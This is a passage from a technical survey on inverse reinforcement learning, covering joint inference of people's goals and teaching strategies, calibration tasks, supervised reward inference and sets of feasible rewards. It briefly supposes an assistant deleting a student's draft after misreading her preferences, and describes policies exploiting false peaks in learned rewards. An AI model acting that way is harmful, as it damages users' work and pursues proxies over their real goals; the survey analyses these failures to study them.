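This error can grow without limit. In the first section's example, drivers brake either 90% or 10% of the time, depending on their goal and on whether they lead by example or make room. Suppose the learner believes that 60% of drivers lead by example, and the car ahead brakes 20 times. Under prior averaging, each braking has a probability of 0.58 if the driver wants the follower to slow and 0.42 otherwise, so the learner ends up with odds of over 600 to 1 in favour of slowing. Under joint inference, the probability that the driver wants the follower to slow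 levels off at 60%. The brakings show that the driver is either leading by example and wants the follower to slow, or making room and wants it to pass, but they can't show which. The learner can judge between the two only from its belief that 60% of drivers lead by example, and prior averaging counts that belief again at every braking.

The joint learner's 60% is the right answer to the problem it was given, but it isn't very useful. Observing more braking will never improve it, and an impossibility theorem shows that any learner that assumes nothing about how people choose faces the same difficulty.

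### Tests with simulated users

Losey and O'Malley ran the full sorting task with 100,000 simulated people, each with a fixed cut-off length and one of the two teaching strategies described in the first section. At each step, the person pointed to one short screw and the robot sorted ten screws using its current belief. When half the people used each strategy and the robot's prior matched this split, the robot made fewer mistakes with prior averaging than with either fixed assumption. Joint inference reduced mistakes further over repeated steps with the same person.

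In another version of the experiment, 90% of people pointed to screws near the cut-off, but the robot started with a wrong prior that treated the two strategies as equally likely. Prior averaging now did worse than a robot that assumed everyone used the common strategy. This is a fair point in favor of using a single model, since averaging with bad weights can do worse than a good guess. Joint inference makes the same inference as prior averaging on the first screw, but over time its performance converged to that of an ideal robot that knew each person's strategy.

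Their second test was closer to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Each simulated person labelled all 64 squares of an 8-by-8 grid with a direction of travel, choosing directions according to

π(u | x, θ, φ) ∝ exp( β [ Q(x, u; θ) + φ ( R(x′; θ) − R(x; θ) ) ] )

At φ = 0 this is the Boltzmann model. At φ = 1 the person leans towards squares with higher immediate reward than the current one, and at φ = −1 towards squares with lower reward. Losey and O'Malley simulated 100 people for each combination of 4, 8 or 16 reward features and a β (which they write as α) of 5, 10 or 20. They drew each person's φ uniformly from between −1 and 1.

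Joint inference lost significantly less reward in all nine conditions than robots that assumed φ = −1 or φ = 1. It also recovered the reward weights significantly more accurately, except with 16 features and β = 5, where it had no significant advantage over assuming φ = 1 (p = 0.498). In that condition the people acted most noisily and the robot had the most weights to estimate, so perhaps the demonstrations held too little information to learn the strategy as well.

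These results are less impressive than they seem because they only show that joint inference beats two poor guesses, φ = −1 and φ = 1. When φ is spread evenly between these extremes, a robot that assumes either one is wrong by 1 on average, while a robot that assumes φ = 0 is wrong by only 0.5. Losey and O'Malley did not include φ = 0 in the comparison, although it is the standard model that most designers would use. They also left out prior averaging.

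The joint learner was worst at recovering φ when people were most reliable. At β = 20, people with different positive values of φ gave nearly the same demonstrations, so the learner could not distinguish those values. This did little harm, since joint inference still lost less reward than inference under the fixed assumptions.

In a last test, with 8 features and β = 10, Losey and O'Malley replaced a growing share of the actions with random ones, which none of the candidate strategies described. The estimate of φ got worse in proportion, but joint inference still lost about as little reward as the ideal robot. But random actions are a mild error, because they don't favour any particular wrong goal. A consistent habit that the candidates leave out could do more damage, and Losey and O'Malley warn that real people may match none of the candidates.

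All the users in these tests were simulated. Apart from the random actions, each followed one of the learner's candidate strategies exactly and kept to it whatever the robot did. Real users might change how they teach once they see what the robot has learned. Losey and O'Malley suggest that a learner could handle this by gradually forgetting old evidence.

### Skill and attention

Joint inference requires a family of possible strategies, and in the simplest family, the strategies differ only in how reliable the person is. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) considers people who steer a mobile robot by remote control through an area with preferred roads, slow zones and zones to avoid. If the robot enters a zone to avoid, the person may not mind being there, or may have steered badly. Repeated demonstrations help to separate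 these explanations, because someone who doesn't mind the zone enters it when that shortens the route, while a poor driver also strays when there is nothing to gain.

One approach uses the maximum causal entropy model and treats the weight on unpredictability as the person's unknown level of expertise. When this weight is unknown, behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards, so the preference weights are made to add up to one.

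In simulations with 20 demonstrations per person, joint inference estimated both expertise and preferences more accurately than learners that held one of them fixed at a deliberately wrong value. If the person was an expert, for example, the learner with fixed expertise assumed low or medium skill. With unskilled people, joint inference correctly estimated that their skill was low but could not distinguish between two low levels. Doubling the number of demonstrations improved its estimate, but not that of the learner with the wrong fixed preferences. The simulations didn't test whether joint inference would beat a value calibrated on known rewards, as in Ghosal and colleagues' study. Unlike that calibration, though, joint inference doesn't require people to adopt a reward that isn't theirs.

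One level of skill per person may still be too crude. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s) of the situation, so that a driver can be reliable on an open road and erratic at junctions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, let reliability vary by feature instead. Their example is a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The probability of a trajectory τ is

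P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(τ) )

where fᵢ(τ) is the trajectory's total for feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they gave it. The two enter only as a product. A weight of 2 with attention 0.1 predicts exactly the same behaviour as a weight of 0.2 with attention 1, so further demonstrations of the same kind can't separate not caring from not attending.

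Merker and colleagues break the tie by asking the person for more demonstrations. Features that a person pursues tend to vary little from one demonstration to the next, while neglected ones vary widely. The robot compares the observed spread of each feature with simulated spreads for people who pursue or ignore that feature, and computes a probability for every subset of features that the person might have neglected. It then names the features in the most probable subset and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When it fits the reward, it assumes that the person paid high attention to those features in the new demonstrations and low attention in the old ones.

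Merker and colleagues tested the question on 12 people with a real robot arm. Scores were scaled so that 1 equals the full range of true reward across the test trajectories. When the robot named the neglected feature, three further demonstrations improved the score by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour. The difference is clear (p < 0.001) but small. The researchers arranged for the robot always to name the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could find that feature from people's demonstrations. The conditions also differed in more than the question, because the adjusted attention weights applied only in the condition with an explanation.

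Observing people in new circumstances can reveal what a learner would otherwise have to ask them. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents who care about one another's welfare to different degrees. Someone who helps a colleague, for example, may enjoy the work or care about the colleague. An agent's effective reward is its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others in its group, where λ is positive for an altruist and negative for someone who enjoys harming others. They proved that a learner can recover the agents' own rewards, up to a constant, if it sees each agent in two groups whose other members behave differently enough. Under these conditions, not knowing the level of altruism adds no further ambiguity. The proof assumes that the agents' choices have settled into a noisy equilibrium, where nobody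 gains by changing strategy alone.

### False beliefs and temptation

Random noise doesn't explain why someone would make the same mistake every evening. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer a person's preferences together with their beliefs about the world, how noisy their choices are and how they discount the future. Some people in the model discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

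Suppose k = 1 and Alice values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10. She starts four steps from a doughnut shop, and the café is two steps beyond it. At the start, the discounted value of the doughnut is 6/5 = 1.2 and that of the meal is 10/7 = 1.4, so she sets out for the café. At the shop door, the values are 6 for the doughnut and 10/3 = 3.3 for the meal, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call someone like Alice naive because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. A sophisticated person with the same tastes foresees it and may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

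The routes are more informative than the final choices. In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two of three occasions and took the long way round to the café on the third. A learner that doesn't model temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the third occasion as noise. Joint inference gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. This probability rises if the learner's prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely.

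Evans and colleagues asked people to make the same judgement as a benchmark. Of 50 participants, 54% said the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model, but their reported margin of 7 percentage points either way includes an even split. The 54% is also a share of participants, while the model's figure is a degree of confidence. The result does count against the idea that participants simply took the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, because nearly all of them would then have said doughnuts.

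Their other experiments give better support. When 120 participants had already seen the person walk to the café twice and knew that the person had accurate information, they rated explanations based on temptation highest. Without that background, participants more often suggested that the person didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop or preferred the farther one, and the model also ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. But these experiments show only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. People can misread one another, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

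People may also have false beliefs about what their actions will do. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) infer the expert's reward together with the expert's beliefs about how the environment responds. It can be hard to tell whether someone wants an outcome or overestimates its chance. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may value the prize enormously or may think the odds are good. Wei and colleagues limit this ambiguity with a prior that favours accurate beliefs about the environment, and a parameter λ sets how strongly.

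The choice of λ strongly affected the inferred reward in a 5-by-5 grid where only one corner held any reward. The learner spread a probability of 1 over the squares, and the right answer was to put all of it on that corner. With λ = 0.5 or 10, it put 0.43 or 0.41 there and most of the rest on neighbouring squares. With λ = 0.001, it put only 0.21 there, scattered the rest, and inferred that the expert expected to move diagonally towards the goal, which the grid didn't allow. The inferred goal was therefore less accurate when φ had more freedom, and improved when the learner strongly assumed that the expert understood the grid. This assumption was true of the simulated expert. Wei and colleagues leave to future work the case of people with biased beliefs, for whom a large λ would be the wrong prior.

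### Habits

Instead of naming particular errors, a learner can let φ be the person's entire policy. This is the idea of Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. They describe a commuter with three routes to work who has taken route A four days running, although route B is shorter. The learner knows that the commuter just wants to arrive quickly. Under Boltzmann rationality each day's choice is independent of the others, so the learner still expects route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan suppose instead that the person makes one noisy choice of policy and then sticks to it:

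P(π) ∝ exp( β J(π) )

where J(π) is the expected discounted reward from following policy π. Better policies are more likely, but four mornings on route A are strong evidence for a policy of taking route A. The prior also favours policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation.

The new model was tested on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The learner knew the reward and had to predict each player's next action. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than chance. With less than three minutes of a player's actions to learn from, the new model did almost as well as one trained on many other people's games. This is rare evidence from real behaviour that it is worthwhile to update beliefs about how a particular person acts.

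The evidence on collaboration is less clear. Laidlaw and Dragan trained artificial partners to play alongside policies drawn at random from their distribution, then tested them with a simulated human. These partners did better than ones trained with the Boltzmann model. Some could remember the human's earlier actions and so adapt to the individual, while the others could only learn behaviour that works well across the whole distribution, much as prior averaging does. The two kinds performed about equally well. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect this is because partners with memory were harder to train, but the result does not support choosing joint inference over prior averaging in this task.

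They did not infer rewards, but they argue that a model which predicts people better when the reward is known should also lead to better inference when it isn't. In Milli and Dragan's work on teaching, a more accurate model of teachers did not improve inference, which gives some reason for doubt. A model of habits also changes how much the learner can infer from a repeated action. Suppose the learner is unsure whether the commuter prefers route A or route B, and the commuter is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the preferred route as the other. Four independent choices of A favour "prefers A" by about 55 to 1. If the commuter chose once and then followed habit, the evidence still favours it by only 2.7 to 1 after four days, or after forty. If people do act from habit, that caution is correct, but the learner then needs to see them in new situations, because watching the same commute for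 longer won't help.

### What joint inference costs

Planning for every pair of goal and strategy soon requires a lot of computation. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues allowed five values for each of five preference weights, which gives 3,124 combinations, excluding the one with every weight at zero. With six levels of expertise, there are 18,744 pairs. To reduce this number, they sampled between 5 and 20 preference vectors for each test, leaving at most 120 pairs. Evans and colleagues also put their continuous quantities on a grid and checked every combination, which is practical for a problem as small as walking to lunch but not for much larger ones.

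Continuous movements add another difficulty. To say how probable a demonstration is, the learner must compare it with everything else the person could have done. If R(ξ, θ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ, the Boltzmann model gives

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp( β R(ξ, θ) ) / Z(θ, β)

where Z adds up the numerator over all possible trajectories. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, call the problem doubly intractable, because Bayes' rule then requires a second sum over all possible rewards. Standard sampling methods avoid the second sum but still need Z. Some earlier methods left Z out, others estimated it from randomly sampled trajectories, and others replaced it with its largest term, exp(β R) for the best trajectory. Hoegerman and Losey proved that the last shortcut becomes exact as β grows, so it suits very reliable people.

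That shortcut is unsafe when β itself is unknown. It sets the probability of a demonstration to exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is how much less reward the demonstration earned than the best one. For any imperfect demonstration this is highest at β = 0, so a learner that used it to infer β would conclude that anyone who makes a mistake acts at random. Hoegerman and Losey avoid this problem by fixing β in advance. Their own method approximates the ratios of Z more accurately by simulating demonstrations under each proposed reward, though this takes more computation. Laidlaw and Dragan need a still larger sum, over all policies. They trained a neural network to generate plausible policies for one known reward, but inferring the reward would require a distribution over policies for every candidate reward.

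A common way to save effort is to search for the single most probable pair (θ, φ) and discard the others. Wei and colleagues do this, as does the second of two methods that Carreno-Medrano and colleagues propose. The search avoids listing every pair in advance, and it loses little if the data are plentiful and single out one explanation. In the screw example, though, the most probable pair after both screws is goal A with a random teacher, at 73%. A learner that keeps only this pair treats A as certain and loses the 18.5% probability of B, which a robot would need when deciding whether to ask another question.

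The most probable pair of goal and strategy can contain the less probable goal. In the case of the guest who leaves her olives, a learner might assign a probability of 40% to her disliking them, 30% to her liking them but being absent-minded, and 30% to her liking them but thinking they are for someone else. The best single explanation is that she dislikes olives, yet the probability that she likes them is 60%. Summing over strategies gets this right, whereas choosing the best pair penalises a goal for being compatible with several ways of acting.

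Searching for the best pair also ignores how narrow a range of values an explanation depends on. In Evans and colleagues' model, temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café is worth more to her than the doughnut, but not much more. Summing over all the possible values therefore lowers the probability of temptation, which is partly why false beliefs ranked higher when the learner had no other information about her. A search for the best pair would pick the values that fit the walk most closely, however narrow the range around them. Wei and colleagues say that standard approximations could recover the full distribution in their setting with little change to the method. That would be most useful where their prior is weak, because many combinations of reward and belief then explain the expert's behavior about equally well.

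## Learning the model from people whose goals are known

In the braking example, a learner using joint inference never became more than 60% sure that the driver wanted the follower to slow, because it couldn't tell which kind of driver she was. Observing her when her goal is known removes most of that doubt. Suppose an experimenter asks her to make the follower slow down, and she brakes. Drivers who lead by example are nine times as likely to brake in this case as drivers who make room, so the probability that she leads by example rises from 60% to 93%. A second such trial raises it to 99%. When she later chooses her own goal and brakes repeatedly, the learner's belief that she wants the follower to slow levels off at 93% after one trial or 99% after two, instead of 60%.

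Calibration tasks are tasks in which the learner already knows the person's goal. Ghosal and colleagues used them to fit β, but in principle they can reveal much more than a single number about how a person acts. Most work on inferring preferences does not use them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that developed separately, one in econometrics and one in machine learning. Both fields start by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. With calibration tasks, researchers can measure some of what they would otherwise have to assume. They can also test the learner by withholding some of the assigned goals and seeing whether it infers them.

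The approach is attractive because nobody has a full list of the ways people go wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on this might delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

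### Two ways to use the data

Calibration produces pairs of a goal and what someone with that goal did. A designer can fit a demonstrator model to these pairs, then use it to search for the goal that best explains a new person's behaviour. Alternatively, she can train a network to infer the reward directly from behaviour, without a demonstrator model.

A fitted model is easier to apply to new circumstances than a direct map from behaviour to reward. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with so little variation that past data alone can't show what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore fitted a model of what car owners want and simulated the lower tax. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on how well the model describes the way people choose. A direct map doesn't require such a description, but it offers no obvious way to predict behaviour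 in conditions outside the training data. Its prior also comes from the mix of goals in the training tasks, whereas a designer can combine a fitted model with any prior.

### Fitting a player's beliefs about physics

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, fit the part of the demonstrator model that describes what the person believes her actions will do. They assume that she follows the maximum causal entropy model, but computes its action values, Qsoft, using her own idea of how the world responds, T_φ, instead of the real dynamics. The learner knows R and looks for the beliefs φ that make her actions most probable. These beliefs are hard to infer because a recording shows where each action took her, but not where she expected it to take her. The action values link her choices to her beliefs, since they must both explain her choices and satisfy the equation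 for Qsoft under T_φ. Reddy and colleagues search for the action values and beliefs together, with a penalty for violating the equation.

The learner needs to see the person pursue more than one known goal. If she always heads for the same target, the learner can explain anything she does by supposing that she thinks every button leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different rewards and require one set of beliefs to explain them all. They also try restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, as if the person had mixed up the buttons. Their method could in principle run without known rewards, but they found that the correct beliefs were usually too hard to learn without them.

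They tested reward inference in simulation, on a 7-by-7 grid where the simulated person confused the direction buttons. Standard maximum causal entropy inference failed to recover her reward, but the same algorithm recovered it accurately when given the beliefs learned from known tasks. Estimating her reward and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than their method. This is direct evidence for learning a person's beliefs from known tasks first rather than inferring them jointly with rewards, but the conditions were favourable. The learner had 1,000 demonstrations for each training task, and the simulated person planned almost perfectly apart from her confusion about the buttons.

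The study with real people instead tested whether an assistant could help players by modelling the physics they expected. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task, and each player gave five demonstrations per task. Unassisted players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best explained their actions ran at a slower speed than the real game. At each button press, the assistant used this fitted physics to predict where the player would expect the lander to go, then chose the action whose real outcome would be closest to that.

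Players succeeded far more often with the assistant (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed far less (F(1,11) = 126.33), with p < 0.0001 for both. Their agreement that the lander did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Reddy and colleagues balanced the order of the two conditions, so practice doesn't explain the difference. Some players therefore had help before they gave any demonstrations, so the assistant used a model fitted to earlier players. Fitting each player's own demonstrations afterwards gave the same model. The players apparently made much the same mistake, although the reported fit varied only one of the game's seven physical parameters and could have missed smaller differences between players.

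It is less clear that the fitted physics describes what the players believed. Someone who understands gravity perfectly but reacts slowly may play as if the game were slower than it is. People may also know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version to save effort, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge. The assistant reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might have helped whatever the players believed, and the study didn't compare it with an assistant that only slowed the lander. Which explanation is right matters little for landing the craft, but it matters more for inferring what players want. If a player's problem was slow reactions, the fitted physics would misdescribe how she plays a slow game where she has time to think.

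### Learning the whole planner

Shah and colleagues tried to learn far more of the demonstrator model. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximately calculate action values. It takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy, and its weights can be adjusted to imitate people who plan badly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce an error, can adjust either the weights or the reward while the other stays fixed.

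Their Algorithm 1 trains the network on 7,000 policies whose rewards are known, then freezes the weights and searches for the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. Algorithm 2 has 8,000 policies and no rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, uses the network to make an initial guess at the rewards, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

All the demonstrators were simulated. They moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One planned optimally, and five had a bias: two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one looked only a short way ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the greatest possible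 true reward this earned. Their results for individual demonstrators give these averages:

| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal planner | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann planner | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (known goals) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (no known goals) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
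| Exact planner, no network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but all of its gain over assuming optimality came from noisy demonstrators. Shah and colleagues suggest that demonstrators without noise gave no gain because a biased person usually still reaches the best square eventually, and a learner can score well knowing little more than where that square is. The largest gains over the Boltzmann assumption came from noisy hyperbolic discounters, where Algorithm 1 scored above 98% and the Boltzmann network about 76%.

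Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy loses more reward than learning the bias gains. With an optimal demonstrator, exact planning earned 98.1% of the possible reward, against 86.9% for Algorithm 1. The table supports their conclusion for demonstrators without noise, including the biased ones, but with noise the exact planner did far worse than the learned one. A fairer comparison would have used an exact planner with its noise level fitted to the known tasks, but Shah and colleagues report no such result. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a learned planner is better than a simple, well-calibrated model.

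Algorithm 2 came within about three percentage points of Algorithm 1 without any known goals, and did better on some demonstrators, such as the overconfident ones. But it depends on starting from an optimal planner. Someone who always pursues what she likes would behave identically to someone with the opposite tastes who always pursues what she dislikes, and an impossibility theorem shows that telling them apart requires an outside assumption. When Shah and colleagues removed the optimal starting point, the score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. Nearly all their demonstrators were close enough to optimal to make an optimal planner a good starting point. Known goals would probably help more with people who are further from optimal.

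### From behaviour straight to reward

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, drop the planner. They treat a demonstration as a sign of what the person wants, whether or not the person is trying to get it. For example, someone might point at a shelf to show where a box should go, and a learner could work out the goal from the gesture if it had been trained on enough gestures paired with their goals.

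A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, turns each demonstration into a list of 100 numbers. A second network pools the demonstrations, regardless of their order, into one description of the task. A third encodes any situation s that the designer asks about, and a last small network combines the description of the task with the encoded situation to predict the reward there. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

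E[ ( predicted reward at S, given demonstrations T − R(S) )² ]

where the average runs over training tasks and over situations S. These situations need not come from the demonstrations, which matters because a person who only points never shows what a finished task looks like. Once the network has inferred a reward for a new person, ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy that does well on it.

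Squared error has a useful property here. The prediction that minimises it is the average reward across all the training tasks that could have produced the same demonstrations. If people follow different strategies φ, that average is

E[ R(s) | T ] = Σ P(φ | T) × E[ R(s) | T, φ ]

The network therefore weights each strategy by how probable the demonstrations make it, as joint inference does, even though nobody specifies the strategies. In the four-screw example from the previous section, imagine a training set of 100,000 teachers, half with goal A and half with goal B. Half the teachers in each group are purposeful and half are random. About 7,000 teachers with goal A show screw 2 and then screw 1, and so do about 1,590 with goal B. Screw 3 is short only under goal B. A network trained to output 1 for short screws and 0 for long ones would therefore learn to output 0.185 for screw 3 after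 those two demonstrations, the same probability of B that joint inference gave. The network must receive both screws together. If it processed each one separately and the designer then combined the outputs as independent evidence, the result would have the same error as prior averaging.

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, as the number of training tasks grows, the inferred reward converges to this average with probability 1, uniformly over situations and over demonstrations of the kind seen in training. The policies that are optimal for it approach the highest expected return possible given what the demonstrations reveal. The theorem assumes that:

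- the sets of situations and actions are compact (for example, closed and bounded ranges of positions), and total rewards are bounded;
- the network's weights also lie in a compact set, and small changes in input produce uniformly small changes in output, whatever the weights;
- the network can represent the average reward exactly, as a continuous function, and training finds the global minimum of the error;
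- the training pairs come from the same distribution as the cases where the learner will be used, and the labelled situations cover every situation that can arise.

Total reward is a sum, so any policy's expected return under an uncertain reward equals its return under the average reward. A robot therefore needs only the average to choose the policy with the best expected return. If the inferred reward is within δ of that average everywhere, the resulting policy's expected return is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the best, or 20δ at the γ = 0.9 used in the experiments. But the average doesn't distinguish a reward that is certainly 0 from one that is equally likely to be 3 or −3, and that difference would be useful to a robot that could ask the person first.

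### Gestures and circles

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the reach task, the arm must move to a hidden goal position, and in the pick-place task, it must carry an object to one. Training normally used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. The score is the average over time of goal proximity, which is 1 at the goal and 0 at the starting distance.

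In one test, the demonstrator reached towards the goal in a pick-place task but never picked anything up. The rewards the method inferred from these gestures led to a proximity of 0.822 (standard error 0.051), compared with 0.903 for a policy trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods scored slightly below 0. This is unsurprising because an arm that copies the gesture leaves the object where it was, and these methods had no access to the labelled tasks.

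The network infers less of the reward from the gestures than this suggests. Every pick-place task uses the same reward for grasping and lifting, which the network can learn from the labelled situations, and only the three coordinates of the goal differ. Schwarzer and colleagues also trained a network to infer just those coordinates and passed them to a ready-made controller, which scored 0.790. The experiment shows that a network can learn what a gesture refers to when the kind of task is specified in advance.

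Systematic errors reduced performance much less than noise did. In one set of reach demonstrations, the arm moved to a point displaced from the goal by a fixed rule, such as the goal's mirror image in the horizontal plane. The network can learn to undo such a rule, and the resulting policies were close to optimal. Random movements destroy information that training cannot recover, although the method still worked well with a great deal of noise.

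A harder set of demonstrations, in which the arm circled the mirror image of the goal, shows how much data the method needs. The columns give the number of labelled situations per task:

| Training tasks | Reach, 100 | Reach, 1,000 | Reach, 10,000 | Pick-place, 100 | Pick-place, 1,000 | Pick-place, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.860 | 0.916 | 0.930 | 0.614 | 0.715 | 0.784 |
| 320 | 0.780 | 0.866 | 0.893 | 0.221 | 0.768 | 0.708 |
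| 80 | 0.495 | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.502 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.957 on reach and 0.903 on pick-place. The standard errors for pick-place are mostly between 0.05 and 0.09, so the small reversals in those columns may be due to chance. Reach needs 80 tasks and 80,000 labels to score 0.79, and a simulator can supply these in moments. Pick-place needs far more, partly because its reward jumps when the object arrives. Where the demonstrations reveal the goal exactly, the average reward has the same jump, which violates the theorem's continuity assumption.

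Schwarzer and colleagues also reran Shah and colleagues' grid benchmark, using 5,000 tasks for training and 2,000 for validation. A version of their network that read the demonstrator's complete policy matched or beat Algorithm 1 for all twelve demonstrators and came close to the maximum score. They conjecture that its advantage comes from skipping the planner, which Algorithm 1 has to learn imperfectly and then invert. If so, Shah and colleagues' discouraging result reflected a weakness of value iteration networks more than a problem with learning from known goals. For these experiments, both teams report results separately for each type of demonstrator, and neither describes a test on a mixed population, where the network would have to infer each demonstrator's type.

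### When people change their behaviour

A learned map is reliable only for behaviour like that in its training data. For example, a network trained on an arm that always moves to the mirror image of the goal will infer the wrong goal from an arm that moves straight to the goal, and will send the robot to the opposite side. The new demonstration may look normal, because the same movement occurred in training with a different goal.

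People have a reason to behave differently in calibration and in use. *Showing versus Doing* models a teacher's demonstration as communication, chosen to show an observer what the reward is. During calibration the learner already knows the reward, so the person may simply do the task, and start teaching only when the learner doesn't know the reward. Milli and Dragan's ordering suggests that this mismatch does less harm than the reverse, in which the learner is trained on people who are teaching and then observes people who are simply doing the task.

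An assistant can also change how a person acts. Reddy and colleagues' players performed 18 actions a minute without the assistant and 84 with it, so the assistant had to interpret behaviour quite unlike the demonstrations used to fit it. It still worked, perhaps because a player's beliefs about physics can stay the same while their habits change. A direct map from recorded play to reward would have no such stable component.

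### Knowing the reward in the training tasks

An experimenter can tell people what to aim for, but can't be sure that they want it. The reward that Reddy and colleagues used for Lunar Lander also penalised speed, tilt and moving away from the landing site. If a player enjoys descending fast, her reward differs from the assumed one, and the fit may attribute her taste for speed to a mistaken belief about gravity. A wrong assumption about the reward can therefore make the model of the person wrong, which affects every later inference that uses it.

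This may be why most of the evidence comes from simulated people rather than real ones. Ghosal and colleagues tested reward inference on seven people. Reddy and colleagues had twelve participants, but inferred rewards only for simulated ones. Shah and colleagues used only programs as demonstrators, as did Schwarzer and colleagues. Merker and colleagues tested their robot arm with people, but set its high and low levels of attention using simulated human feedback.

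Assigned goals also tend to be small ones, such as landing between flags or collecting points. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, according to Rawat and Rust, inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and nobody could label those trips with what the travellers wanted.

### Rewards that a policy can exploit

Even when the training rewards are correct, the learner sees them only in labelled situations. Suppose one situation in a thousand has a true reward of −1 and the network predicts 3. This adds only 0.016 to the average squared error, so training does little to correct it. A policy trained to maximize the predicted reward may still find that situation and stay there.

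Schwarzer and colleagues found that the method sometimes inferred rewards with false peaks when the labelled situations left out regions that a policy might explore. In pick-place, fitting the large reward for success also made the network less accurate on the small rewards for approaching and grasping the object, and policies trained on the result often never grasped the object. Schwarzer and colleagues reduced the problem by gradually raising the share of examples from pick-and-place movements from 5% to 20% during training. Those examples came from a scripted controller that could already do the task, and a designer may not have such a controller for a new task.

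Imitation methods can guard against such exploits by keeping the policy close to the demonstrations. This doesn't help when the demonstrator only points, or circles the wrong place. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the policy close to the labelled situations instead, or labelling the situations the policy visits and training again. New labels take almost no effort to produce in a simulator, but if only a person can judge the reward, she must rate whatever odd situations each new policy finds.

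## Keeping a set of possible goals instead of one

In the braking example, joint inference never improved on its starting estimate of how many drivers lead by example. A learner with no basis for such an estimate could instead report that both goals are possible and look for an action acceptable under either. For example, it could drop back a little, which would waste only a few seconds if the driver wanted it to pass.

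Several researchers now use inverse reinforcement learning methods that return every reward function the behaviour and the assumptions allow. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) describe this as postponing the choice of one reward. This keeps what the learner has inferred separate from whatever someone later adds to get a single answer.

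### Rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator

The idea goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Assume that the person is optimal and that the reward R(x) depends only on the situation. Let V(x) be the total discounted reward that the person collects from situation x onwards. A reward function fits the behaviour if, in every situation x and for every alternative action u,

E[ V(x′) | x, chosen action ] ≥ E[ V(x′) | x, u ]

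The immediate reward does not appear because it is the same whichever action the person takes. V is a weighted sum of the rewards, so each inequality is linear in R. Any mixture of two reward functions that fit will therefore also fit.

Suppose Anna can be in the hall or the garden of a house, and in either place she can stay or move to the other. She always goes to the garden and stays there. With γ = 0.9, her value is 10 R(garden) in the garden and R(hall) + 9 R(garden) in the hall. In both places, her choice is at least as good as the alternative exactly when R(garden) ≥ R(hall). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, half of all possible reward pairs fit her behavior, including some where she strongly prefers the garden and some where she barely prefers it.

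When the reward can depend on the action too, the requirement is that no action has a higher value than the person's own behaviour:

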